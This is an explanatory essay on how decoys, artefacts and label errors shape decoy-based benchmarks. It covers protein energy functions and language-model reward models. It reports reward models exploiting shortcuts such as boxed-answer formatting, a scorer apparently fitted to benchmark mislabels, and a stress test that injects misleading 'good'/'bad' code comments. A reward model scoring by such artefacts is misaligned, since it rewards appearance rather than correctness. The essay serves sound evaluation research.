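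$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The integral takes each possible score for the true answer and multiplies its likelihood by the chance that all the decoys fall below it. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give a simple approximation that is accurate to a quarter of a percentage point for sets of up to 1,000. A pairwise accuracy of 90% corresponds to $d' = 1.81$, and the same scorer then performs as follows.

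| Decoys | Chance | Lower bound | Top-1 accuracy if scores are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 73% | 78% |
| 9 | 10% | 39% | 61% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.003% | 26% |
| 999 | 0.1% | practically 0 | 9% |

The scorer is equally good in every row. Conversely, the same top-1 accuracy requires a better scorer on a benchmark with more decoys. By Hacker and Ratcliff's table, 70% accuracy requires a $d'$ of 0.74 with one decoy, 1.49 with three and 2.09 with nine.

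The arithmetic also helps separate the effect of more decoys from the effect of harder ones. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on language models and reward models for mathematics, contrasts accuracies above 95% on the maths part of the first RewardBench, which has one decoy per item, with accuracies of around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH, which has nine. If a scorer gets 5% of pairs wrong, adding decoys of the same difficulty until there are nine can make it fail at most 9 × 5%, or 45%, of items, even if each decoy beats the true answer on a different set of items. It would still score at least 55%, so the individual comparisons in RewardMATH must also be harder. One likely reason, according to *AceMath*, is that humans wrote the correct solutions in RewardBench, which differed in style from the machine-written decoys.

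### How far ahead must the true answer be?

A true answer has to beat the highest-scoring decoy, and the highest score tends to rise as the set grows. Suppose the decoys' scores are independent and normal, and measure each score in standard deviations above the decoys' mean. The share of decoys above a level $z$ shrinks roughly as $\exp(-z^2/2)$, so the expected number above it is about $N\exp(-z^2/2)$. The highest decoy should lie near the level where this number falls to one:

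$$N e^{-z^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = \sqrt{2\ln N}$$

This formula omits a slowly changing factor in the normal tail, so it slightly overestimates the highest decoy score. The relative error shrinks as $N$ grows. The last column of the table gives the margin $z$ at which a true answer with a fixed score would beat all $N$ decoys 90% of the time, found by solving $\Phi(z)^N = 0.9$.

| Decoys | Average score of the highest decoy | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | Margin for a 90% chance of winning |
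|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The required margin grows slowly with the number of decoys, rising by only 1.5 standard deviations from a thousand decoys to a million. But a small set can't show whether a scorer has the margin needed for a large pool. A true answer three standard deviations above the mean beats nine decoys 99% of the time but a thousand decoys only 26% of the time. If a user plans to pick one response from a thousand, a perfect result against nine decoys per item is weak evidence that the scorer will pick well.

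Physicists use the same calculation to explain why proteins fold reliably. Schafer and colleagues treat the energies of the misfolded shapes as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\bar{E}$ and standard deviation $\Delta E$. With $\Omega$ such shapes, the lowest misfolded energy should lie where the expected number of shapes falls to about one:

$$E_0 = \bar{E} - \Delta E\sqrt{\frac{2S_0}{k_B}} = \bar{E} - \Delta E\sqrt{2\ln\Omega}$$

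Here $S_0 = k_B\ln\Omega$ is the entropy of the misfolded shapes, which measures how many there are, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The second form is the decoy formula with the sign reversed, because low energies are good. It shows that the lowest wrong energy falls as the number of competitors grows, which explains why threading was such an easy test. The database of known folds that threading uses offers few competitors, a program that assembles fragments offers more, and a fully flexible chain offers more still.

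Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes (2013), in *Frustration in Biomolecules*, call the requirement that the native energy lie well below $E_0$ the "gap condition". Without the gap, a chain would get stuck in competing shapes. They also estimate that a compact chain with some of its helices already formed has an entropy of about $0.6\,k_B$ per amino acid. For ubiquitin's 76 amino acids, that gives $e^{45.6}$, or about $6 \times 10^{19}$, competing shapes, and the lowest energy among them should be about 9.5 standard deviations below the mean. For the 35,650 ubiquitin decoys that Park and Levitt built, the formula gives 4.6 standard deviations. If the energies in both sets have the same spread, an energy function could pass the decoy test by placing the native energy only about half as far below the mean as an unrestricted search would require.

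### When the assumptions fail

The square-root rule depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. Some scorers give most wrong answers sensible scores but occasionally give one a score that is far too high. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard model of this behaviour. Its tail shrinks as a power of the distance instead of exponentially, so the highest score grows with the cube root of $N$. The comparison below holds the standard deviation at one.

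| Share of decoys above the level | Normal scores | Heavy-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 | about 60 |

A decoy scored 60 standard deviations above the mean will outrank the true answer at any realistic margin. Testers calculate the Z-score from the decoys in the set, and a small set will usually contain no extreme ones, so the Z-score usually won't reflect them. If a scorer badly overrates one wrong response in a thousand, a set of nine has less than a 1% chance of including one. Testers who have many scored decoys can plot the upper tail directly, but extrapolating beyond the largest set they have tried is risky.

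Correlation between decoys has a milder effect in this model. Similar shapes have similar energies, and Ferreiro and colleagues note that they fall into groups, or basins, that are far fewer than the shapes. If 1,000 decoys amount to 50 distinct mistakes, their highest score will look more like the highest of 50 independent decoys. The independence assumption does little harm for proteins. Schafer and colleagues report that more detailed calculations that allow for correlations between energies give thermodynamic results close to those of the simple model.

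A scorer with 90% pairwise accuracy against each of nine decoys could have a top-1 accuracy anywhere from 10% to 90%. It would be 90% if all nine decoys outscore the true answer on the same items, as would happen if they were rewordings of one wrong answer, and 10% if each does so on different items. Nine rewordings therefore test little more than one decoy does, even though random guessing would still get only 10% of items right.

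### How many items?

A benchmark is a sample of prompts, so its result would be somewhat different with other prompts of the same kind. For top-1 accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 items, 183 of them in its maths domain. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% confidence interval is ±2.1 percentage points for 1,865 items and ±6.6 points for 183. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

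The benchmark's overall score is less precise than a simple average over its 1,865 items would be. Malik and colleagues give the six domains equal weight, so the 102 items with several right answers, which they score by a separate rule, count as much as the 495 items in the largest domain. If each domain's score were a simple accuracy of 70%, the interval for the overall score would be ±2.5 points, about the same as for 1,290 equally weighted items.

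Small differences in a single domain are therefore hard to interpret. The two scorers with the highest overall results in Malik and colleagues' table got 77.6% and 72.7% in maths, or 142 and 133 correct items. The interval around the first result runs from 71.6% to 83.6% and includes the second. However, both scorers saw the same prompts, so it is better to compare them only on the items that one got right and the other got wrong. If there were 15 such items, split 12 to 3, two equally good scorers would show a gap this large by chance about 4% of the time. If there were 29, split 19 to 10, they would do so about 14% of the time. Both splits give the same two percentages, so benchmark developers should publish results for each item as well as the averages.

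Extra decoys do not narrow the confidence interval for top-1 accuracy at a given score, since each item still yields one pass or fail. They can, however, make pairwise accuracy look more precise than it is. RewardMATH's 483 problems produce 4,347 pairs, but the nine pairs for each problem share a true answer, so they are not independent. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error accounts for this dependence. In their example of 2,958 pairs from 109 patients, it gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, while treating the pairs as independent would give 0.6.

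The top score on a long leaderboard also tends to overstate that scorer's true accuracy, by the same mathematics that applies to the highest decoy score. The best of 100 normal draws lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If 100 scorers each had a true accuracy of 70% and independent luck on 183 items, the winner's expected score would be about 78.5%. Scorers tested on the same prompts share some of their luck, so the real overstatement is smaller, but the winner will probably still do somewhat worse on new prompts.

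## When is a decoy too easy to reject?

A decoy is too easy when a scorer can reject it without detecting what is wrong with it. This often happens because the true answers and the decoys come from different sources. In protein structure prediction, native structures come from experiments, while decoys come from prediction programs. In a reward-model benchmark, people may have written the correct answers and a language model the wrong ones. The two groups can then differ in ways that have nothing to do with correctness, such as a slightly distorted angle or a particular layout for the final answer. A scorer that responds to such artefacts can do almost perfectly on the benchmark but much worse when all the candidates come from one source, as when a user samples 16 responses from the same policy.

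Park and Levitt's second requirement was that decoys should resemble real proteins in everything except the overall fold, so that they would not be too easy to reject. Many of the decoy sets that protein scientists later used did not meet this requirement.

### Native structures that stand out

Handl, Knowles and Lovell (2009), in *Artefacts and biases affecting the evaluation of scoring functions on decoy sets*, examined 149 decoy sets from ten collections. They separately calculated the six terms of Amber99, a physics-based energy function. Four terms cover the geometry of chemical bonds, one covers the attraction and repulsion between nearby atoms (van der Waals forces), and one covers electric charge. A seventh term estimated the effect of the surrounding water. For each set, they checked whether the native structure had the set's highest or lowest value for any term.

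The native structure had the highest or lowest value on at least one of seven scoring terms in 139 of the 149 sets that Handl and colleagues examined, according to their text, or 138 according to their table. Seven terms give at most 14 extreme structures per set, so a person who knew nothing about folding could usually cut the candidates to 14 and still have the right one. In the sets that Tsai and colleagues built, with about 1,400 decoys each, a structure picked at random would be among those 14 about 1% of the time. The native structure was among them in all 30 of the Tsai sets that Handl and colleagues used.

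| Decoy collection | Sets | Full energy ranks native first | One torsion term ranks native first | Native is an extreme on some term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta, earlier collection | 42 | 33 | 41 | 42 |
| Rosetta, Tsai and colleagues | 30 | 18 | 26 | 30 |
| Models based on related proteins | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| Loop models | 15 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| CASP predictions, 2008 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Five other collections | 34 | 25 | 26 | 34 |
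| Total | 149 | 92 | 107 | 138 |

The torsion term in the fourth column found the native structure more often than the complete energy function did. It measures improper torsion, roughly how far a group of atoms that should lie flat departs from a plane. This has little to do with whether the chain has the right fold. Handl and colleagues traced the term's success on the Rosetta decoys to a single angle in two amino acids, asparagine and glutamine. All the Rosetta decoys had the same distortion in this angle, which the experimental structures lacked. A scorer sensitive to this angle would have seemed excellent at recognising folds.

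The same terms were almost useless for choosing among imperfect structures. The decoy closest to the native structure was among the extremes in only 6 of the 149 sets. So a researcher who chose a scorer by its ranking of the native structure would have learned very little about how well it would work in prediction.

Some of these artefacts are easy to reduce. Before the test, a researcher can move every structure, native and decoy alike, to a nearby energy minimum. This corrects small distortions, and the torsion term identified far fewer native structures afterwards. Other differences remain: in three of the older collections, van der Waals forces alone identified 16 of 21 native structures before minimisation and 14 afterwards. Many of these decoys came from programs that used simplified chains in the early stages, without tracking every atom, which left the atoms too badly packed for a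 small adjustment to fix. Bad packing is a real fault in a protein model, but a scorer can detect it without assessing the fold, and a badly packed model of the correct fold would fail in the same way.

Testing a scorer on several decoy sets gives limited protection, because the sets can share a weakness. Handl and colleagues checked decoy sets against individual energy terms, and they suggest that developers do the same with each new set before anyone uses it to compare scorers.

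### Easy for one scorer, hard for another

How easy a decoy is to reject also depends on the scorer. Handl and colleagues explain this with a puzzle in which the right answer is a square, which has four corners, equal sides and right angles. Suppose a program makes decoys by looking only for shapes with four corners. Counting corners won't separate the square from these decoys, but measuring the sides or angles will. If the program had looked only for equal sides instead, measuring the sides wouldn't separate them.

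They found the same effect in proteins. Rosetta's simplified energy function is a weighted sum of terms, and they varied three of the weights from a tenth to ten times their usual values. At each setting, they generated 1,000 decoys for each of six small proteins. For several proteins, the more weight a term had during the search, the less useful its value was for identifying which decoys were closer to the native structure. In some cases, decoys that scored better on the term were further from the native structure.

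A developer can therefore make a scorer look good by testing it on decoys from a program that didn't account for what the scorer measures. Decoys can also make a scorer look worse than it is. Handl and colleagues cite a 1995 comparison of eight energy functions on decoys from a simulation that used one of them, Amber4. That function came last, and they argue this was at least partly because the simulation had already searched for structures with good Amber4 scores.

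The choice of decoys can also make a test easier. The near misses that Tsai and colleagues added to their sets all lie close to the native structure and therefore fairly close to each other, which helps consensus scorers. One such scorer's rank correlation with true quality was below 0.5 for 3 of 30 proteins on the full sets, and for 22 when the added near misses were left out.

### Rebuilding the native structure

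Tsai and colleagues controlled for one difference between their native structures and their decoys. The native side chains came from experiments, while a program had added the decoys' side chains, choosing each from a library of common shapes. They removed the side chains from each native structure and rebuilt them with the same program. This left the backbone unchanged, so an energy function that recognised the fold should still have scored the native structure far better than the decoys.

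The margin mostly disappeared. The table gives the average Z-score of the native structure under their combined all-atom energy, where more negative is better.

| Proteins | Number | Original side chains | Rebuilt side chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helices only | 36 | −7.77 | −1.26 |
| Helices and sheets | 29 | −1.94 | −0.44 |
| Sheets only | 13 | −1.04 | −1.07 |
| All | 78 | −4.48 | −0.92 |

If the decoys' energies follow a normal distribution, a structure whose energy is 4.48 standard deviations below the average ranks ahead of practically all of 1,400 decoys, while one only 0.92 below ranks behind about 250 of them. The helical proteins account for more than four-fifths of the change and the proteins made only of sheets show none, a difference that an average over the whole set would have hidden.

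The control probably overcorrects. Correct side-chain positions are part of the true structure, so a good scorer should reward them. The rebuilt side chains also often fit badly. On a measure of clashes between atoms, the native structures went from 1.44 standard deviations better than the average decoy to 3.10 worse. One likely reason is that the decoys had gone through a refinement step that could shift the backbone to relieve clashes, while the native backbone stayed fixed. The problem was concentrated in the NMR structures, whose side chains differ more from the shapes in the library. So −4.48 overstates how well the energy function identified the fold, and −0.92 probably understates it.

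### Human solutions and GPT-4 errors

Reward models that score above 95% on the maths items in *RewardBench* (2024) may do so partly because people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the wrong ones.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* notes that the correct solutions in the benchmark had consistently fewer steps than the wrong ones. People wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, and people often skip steps that a language model writes out. A reward model that scored shorter solutions higher would therefore do well without checking any mathematics.

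A second problem, raised in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, is that about 20% of the annotations in the dataset behind these items may be wrong. If some of the "wrong" solutions are right, a scorer that judged only correctness would have no reason to prefer the human solution in those pairs and would struggle to score above 95%. A scorer that recognised human writing could still pass 95% without difficulty. The share of mislabelled solutions in the benchmark could be much lower than 20%, because many of the source dataset's annotations concern single steps.

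The clearest artefact is the format of the final answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) first reported that every correct solution put its answer in a box, using a LaTeX command, while every wrong solution put it under the heading "Answer". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeats the finding and credits *reWordBench*. A one-line program that picked the boxed answer would score 100% on these items, better than any of the reward models.

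To test whether reward models used the format, Wu and colleagues moved the box from the correct answer to the wrong one and left the reasoning unchanged. They tested ten scorers, all near the top of the RewardBench rankings. Accuracy fell for nine of them, and the average drop was about ten percentage points. The largest drop was from 95% to 73%, for the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 94% before the swap and 95% after it, so it did not depend on the format, although all ten scorers could have used it.

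Neither 95% nor 73% is the Skywork model's accuracy without the artefact, because the swap turns an advantage for the correct answer into an equal disadvantage. Let $m$ be the correct solution's lead when both answers have the same format, and let $b$ be the bonus for a box. The scorer passes an original item if $m + b > 0$ and a swapped item if $m - b > 0$. As long as $b$ is never negative,

$$P(m > b) \;\le\; P(m > 0) \;\le\; P(m > -b)$$

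so the accuracy with matching formats lies somewhere between 73% and 95%. The scores themselves support this account. After the swap, the correct solutions' scores fell and the wrong solutions' scores rose.

Wang and colleagues point out another artefact in RewardBench. GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some of the difficult chat questions, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. This bias comes from how the true answer was chosen, so it can arise even when the two responses look alike.

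### One rewriter for all the correct solutions

Kim and colleagues designed RewardMATH to remove the difference between human and machine writing. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution to each problem in a more detailed, step-by-step form, and several language models supplied the nine wrong solutions. Most reward models scored around 30% or lower, a larger drop than the extra decoys alone can explain.

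The order of the reward models changed as well. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia, which has only 1.4 billion parameters, had been near the top in RewardBench's maths section. On RewardMATH it scored below Beaver-7B-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. Greater difficulty alone would have lowered the scores but left the order roughly the same, so the change suggests that the two benchmarks measure different abilities. Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH predicts the results of trained policies much better than RewardBench does.

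RewardMATH may have an artefact of its own. GPT-4 rewrote all the correct solutions, while the wrong ones came from a mixture of models, so any habit specific to GPT-4 is more common in the correct solutions. Tsai and colleagues avoided this kind of mismatch by running the native structure through the same program that had produced the decoys' side chains.

The low scores suggest that the GPT-4 style of the correct solutions did not make the test easy for most reward models. If these models had given that style much higher scores, they would have ranked the correct solution first far more often. But a model that penalises the style would lose points for a reason unrelated to mathematics, so the scores could also be too low.

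The results for judges are harder to interpret. Only judges from the GPT-4 family avoided near-zero scores, which may be entirely because they were strong models. However, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses, and GPT-4 had rewritten the correct solutions in this test. To separate the two explanations, a tester could have a different model rewrite the correct solutions and see whether the GPT-4 judges keep their lead. GPT-4 could also rewrite the wrong solutions, but then someone must check that it has not corrected the mistakes.

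*AceMath* describes a benchmark that takes both correct and wrong solutions from the same eight language models, so no single style marks the correct ones. Each model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the reward model chooses from eight drawn at random from these 64. The stronger models write more of the correct solutions, so a reward model could still score higher by recognising their style. Comparing only solutions by the same model would remove this advantage, but it would leave out problems that a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

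### Checking with style alone

A direct way to look for artefacts is to test how well a scorer does when it cannot judge correctness. For text, this scorer is a style-only classifier, a simple model that uses features such as a response's length, number of steps and answer format. The tester fits it to some of the items and tests it on the rest. Handl and colleagues did something similar with individual energy terms. The rule of choosing the boxed answer is a style-only classifier with a single feature.

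If the classifier does much better than chance, the benchmark contains a shortcut. This doesn't prove that a particular scorer uses it, as InternLM2-20B-Reward shows. The tester can learn more by separately checking the items where style points to the wrong response. Suppose a style rule is right on 90% of items and a reward model scores 95% overall. It could be right on 99% of the items where the rule works and only 59% of those where it fails. The 59% is a better guide to its accuracy when style gives no help. A benchmark can also vary style and correctness separately, as *RM-Bench* (2024) does with its style variants.

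If the classifier does no better than chance, the features it used probably don't give the decoys away, but other features still might. A tester who counted steps in the RewardBench solutions but ignored the answer format would have missed the box around the answer, and a large reward model can detect patterns that no tester has thought to list.

A style difference between true answers and decoys can be a real sign of error rather than an artefact. Length could be one such sign, because a language model that goes wrong in a calculation may write a longer solution. But the difference is useful only if it also holds among the responses the scorer will judge in use. The boxed answers in RewardBench fail this test, because a policy that boxes its answers will box the wrong ones too.

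Testers can also add an artefact on purpose. Wu and colleagues did this with short Python programs, adding the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the wrong one. The comments don't affect what the programs do. Eight of the ten scorers fell below 50% accuracy, and one went from 96% to 10%. That same scorer still got 90% when both programs had the comment "bad", so its accuracy fell mainly because the comments differed. Testers can use this method to see how easily a scorer is misled, but not to find out whether an existing benchmark already contains a misleading pattern.

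### Paraphrasing both sides

Paraphrasing is meant to remove style differences without the tester having to identify them first. One language model rewords both the correct response and the decoy, so that both end up in its style. Handl and colleagues similarly applied minimisation to both native structures and decoys.

Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to reword the prompts and both responses in RewardBench. Most scorers' accuracy fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. The researchers left out the maths and code items, where a small change in wording can change whether an answer is right, so the paraphrase test does not cover the items with boxed answers.

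A scorer's accuracy can fall after paraphrasing for several reasons. The scorer may have relied on the original style, or it may have been trained on the benchmark's responses and memorised which ones were correct. In the extreme case Wu and colleagues describe, a scorer that has memorised everything could get 100% on the original items and 0% on the altered ones. The paraphrase may also have changed the meaning. A language model can repair a mistake in a decoy or add one to a correct response, and either change lowers the measured accuracy of even a good scorer. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable, but they could not guarantee that the rest were.

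They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase and compared it with one trained in the standard way on the same data. The altered version of the benchmark in this table includes 28 alterations, including paraphrases, typing errors and format changes.

| Category | Standard, original | Paraphrase-trained, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
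|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The standard reward model beat the paraphrase-trained one in every category on the original benchmark, but did worse in every category except safety on the altered benchmark. Neither model had safety-specific training data. A developer who used only the original benchmark would have thought that paraphrase training had made the reward model worse. Among seven existing reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

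A scorer can also pass the paraphrase test while being poor at judging correctness. *Reward Under Attack* examines process reward models, which score a solution one step at a time. Rewording a correct solution barely changed their scores, but they often failed to detect deliberately corrupted reasoning. A scorer that gave every response the same score would pass the paraphrase test too. Testers therefore need to check that the score stays the same when only the wording changes and falls when the answer becomes wrong.

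### Hiding the question

Whether a response is correct usually depends on the question. To test whether a scorer relies on the question, a tester can delete it and score the responses alone. If the deleted question asked for Australia's capital, a scorer choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney" should do no better than chance. If it still picks the true answer in most such pairs, it must be using some other difference between the true answers and the decoys.

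When responses are longer, a scorer can legitimately do well without seeing the question. Two of the three decoys in the triangle problem from *RewardBench 2* state that 80° is more than 90°, which is false whatever the question was. Many solutions also restate the problem at the start, so deleting the prompt doesn't hide the problem from the scorer. The check works best on decoys that are sensible answers to a slightly different question. A tester can make one by changing one number in the problem, solving it, and then removing any restatement of the problem from both the decoy and the true solution.

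Suppose a reward model's accuracy is 95% with the question and 80% without it. The 80% is evidence that most of the items can be solved without the question, but not that the reward model solves them that way when the question is present. It may use the question to judge many of them and rely on style only when the question is missing. The 15-point drop therefore doesn't show that the question matters for only 15% of items.

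A similar check is possible with proteins. The sequence corresponds to the question, so a scorer that ignores it should not be able to tell which fold is right for that sequence. Tsai and colleagues' measure of hydrogen bonding along the backbone comes close to ignoring the sequence, because nearly all amino acids have the same backbone atoms. It still strongly favoured the crystal structures, though it could not pick out the better decoys. It was probably detecting well-formed hydrogen bonds, which an accurate structure of any protein would have.

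In drug discovery, the corresponding check is a ligand-only baseline. A docking program predicts how a small molecule, or ligand, fits into a protein and scores the fit. Developers test these scores on a mix of molecules known to bind to the protein and decoys that supposedly do not. A ligand-only baseline is given the molecules but not the protein. If the known binders tend to be heavier than the decoys, for example, the baseline can separate them by weight. It can also do well by recognising families of similar molecules, because chemists often make many variants of a successful drug.

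If a docking scorer does no better than the ligand-only baseline, the test gives no evidence that the scorer has learned how molecules fit into proteins. The scorer may still have learned this, since both could reach the same ranking in different ways. A more direct check is to keep the ligands and replace the protein with an unrelated one. A scorer that uses the protein should then change its ranking. The equivalent check for a reward model is to attach each pair of responses to a different question. If the model still scores the original correct answer higher by the same margin, its scores depend little on the question.

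## When is a decoy too close to the true answer?

A decoy that matches the true answer in style but contains one small mistake is a hard, useful test. It is too close only when the tester cannot show that it is wrong.

The benchmark records a failure whenever a scorer ranks a decoy above the answer marked as true. This can happen in four situations.

| Situation | Prompt | Marked true | Marked wrong |
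|---|---|---|---|
| The decoy is a near miss | What is 15% of 240? | 10% is 24 and 5% is 12, so the answer is 36. | 10% is 24 and 5% is 12, so the answer is 34. |
| The decoy is right | What is the chance that a fair coin lands heads? | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| The "true" answer is wrong | What are the norms of business etiquette in Japan? | Women should take the lead in meetings. | Use formal titles, be punctual and avoid criticism. |
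| Experts disagree | What is the smallest natural number? | 1 | 0 |

Only a failure on the near miss shows a fault in the scorer. When the decoy is right or experts disagree, a good scorer should give the two answers similar scores, so their order will be close to random. When the "true" answer is wrong, a good scorer will fail the item every time. The etiquette example paraphrases a benchmark item that Land and Bikel (2026) found in an audit, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

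*Just Ask Jev* (2026) uses similar categories to audit a model that detects alignment failures. It separates the detector's own errors from definite label defects, questions of interpretation, and cases at the edge of what the benchmark measures. The auditors read four items from a benchmark of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and all four were questions of interpretation. The benchmark's labels recorded whether an answer was correct, which is not quite the same as whether it was sycophantic. The question itself can also be broken, as in another benchmark where dozens of items contained unfilled placeholders instead of names or numbers.

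### How precise is a native structure?

Protein scientists have a physical reason to count some decoys as correct. The native structure lies at the bottom of an energy basin, a region of similar shapes whose energy falls as they get closer to the native one. Tsai and colleagues wanted decoys within about 4 Å of the native structure because shapes further away may lie outside the basin, where a scorer can't be expected to favour them. A scorer that ranks a decoy inside the basin above the crystal structure has still identified the right fold, so the tester can pass the item if the top-ranked structure is anywhere in the basin.

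The cutoff is partly a matter of choice. Tsai and colleagues could refine decoys toward the native structure only when the decoys started within about 2 Å of it, so the basin of their energy function was probably narrower than 4 Å. A researcher who needs the exact position of a side chain, for example to design a drug, would want an even stricter cutoff.

The experiment that supplies the true answer has limited precision too. Tsai and colleagues' 25 X-ray structures scored much better on hydrogen bonding than their 53 NMR structures, but the size of the gap varied by energy term. The table gives the native structures' average Z-scores on three terms after the team rebuilt the side chains. A negative score is better than the average decoy's.

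| Energy term | X-ray | NMR |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bonds along the backbone | −3.11 | −0.24 |
| Van der Waals forces | −0.66 | +4.47 |
| Exposed surface area | −0.99 | −0.95 |

Hydrogen bonds and van der Waals forces depend on exact distances between atoms, and an error of a fraction of an ångström can break a bond or create a clash. Exposed surface area depends more on overall shape, and the two kinds of structure did equally well on this term. An NMR structure therefore seems accurate enough to test a scorer that measures overall shape, but not one that measures atomic detail. The two groups contain different proteins, which may explain some of the gap.

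Numerical answers raise the same problem. If the answer key gives 3.1, it cannot show whether 3.12 or 3.14 is the better response.

### Scoring several right answers

Some prompts have several answers that are all clearly right. *RewardBench 2* has a domain for them, called Ties. Malik and colleagues combine two conditions in its score. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one:

$$\min(\text{right}) > \max(\text{wrong})$$

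The gap between right and wrong must also be larger than the spread among the right answers:

$$\min(\text{right}) - \max(\text{wrong}) > \max(\text{right}) - \min(\text{right})$$

Here are invented scores from two reward models for "Name a color of the rainbow".

| Response | Model that passes | Model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Orange | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Yellow | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Green | 8.1 | 8.4 |
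| Blue | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Indigo | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Violet | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Pink (wrong) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Brown (wrong) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.7 | 2.6 |

Both models meet the first condition because they rank all seven colours above pink. The failing model breaks the second because the gap between its scores for red and indigo is much larger than the gap between indigo and pink. If the reference model gives every response equal probability and β is 1, the ideal policy for the failing model would answer "red" about 13 times as often as "indigo", but "indigo" only 1.6 times as often as "pink". Training would mostly teach the policy to say "red" rather than which answers are correct. Malik and colleagues designed the second condition so that the reward for being correct outweighs the pressure to give fewer kinds of correct answer.

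Picking out a single right answer and treating several right answers alike seem to be partly separate skills. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets. On Ties, the best models trained on each dataset alone scored 62.4% and 56.0%, while the best model trained on both scored 87.6%. In maths, the model trained on both did no better than the stronger of the two single-dataset models.

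The rule is sensitive to doubtful labels because it depends on the most extreme scores. Some people leave indigo out of the rainbow. If the tester marked indigo as wrong, the passing model's gap would shrink from 1.7 to 0.2, the difference between the scores for violet and indigo. The spread would be 0.5, so the model would fail even though its scores had not changed.

### What random label errors do

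Suppose a fraction $e$ of pairs have their labels swapped at random, and a scorer truly gets a fraction $a$ of pairs right. The benchmark gives it credit when both the scorer and the label are right, and also when both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 10% of pairs are mislabelled, a perfect scorer has a measured accuracy of 90%, one that is right 95% of the time has 86%, and one that guesses still has 50%. Random labelling errors don't change the order of the scorers on average, but they shrink the differences between them, so a true difference of five points appears as four. The tester needs over 50% more items to detect that difference as reliably as with clean labels.

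A correct answer among the decoys lowers a good scorer's measured accuracy less than a swapped label does. A perfect scorer is equally likely to rank either of two correct answers first, so it is marked wrong on about half of such items, compared with every item whose labels are swapped.

The formula also sets a ceiling on the accuracy a scorer can measure without agreeing with wrong labels. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, that ceiling is about 90% on a large test, so a scorer that measures 96% must be agreeing with some of the wrong ones. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, estimates its ceiling from a sample of 197 clips. Labels were 99.3% accurate where two labelling sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they disagreed, for a weighted average of 97.1%. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not what limited its score.

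Agreement with wrong labels can therefore be a sign that a scorer has been fitted to the benchmark. Land and Bikel found that most reward models agreed with the wrong labels no more often than other language models did. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score in Malik and colleagues' table. It agreed with 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would add two points to its score. The model's 40 million training pairs may have included some of the benchmark's items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which from its responses.

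### When the errors follow a model's blind spots

Label errors do more harm when they come from one model's consistent mistakes. Suppose a language model labels every pair and gets 10% wrong, always on the kinds of problem it cannot solve. A reward model that learned to copy those labels would score 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%, while a perfect reward model would score 90%. The benchmark would rank them in the wrong order, and adding more items with the same labeller would only make the wrong result look more certain.

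The errors can also be concentrated in one topic. If all of them fall in a topic that makes up a fifth of the benchmark, half the labels in that topic are wrong. A perfect scorer would then get 50% accuracy on that topic, the same as guessing.

Automatic labels for the steps of a solution can be wrong. *SCAN* (2025) describes the usual labeling method, Monte Carlo estimation. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. But a weak model may fail to finish a solution that is correct so far, which makes a good step look bad. A bad step can also look good if the model notices and repairs the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found large differences from human labels regardless of the model's ability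 or the number of completions. More completions reduce random variation but don't remove errors the model makes consistently.

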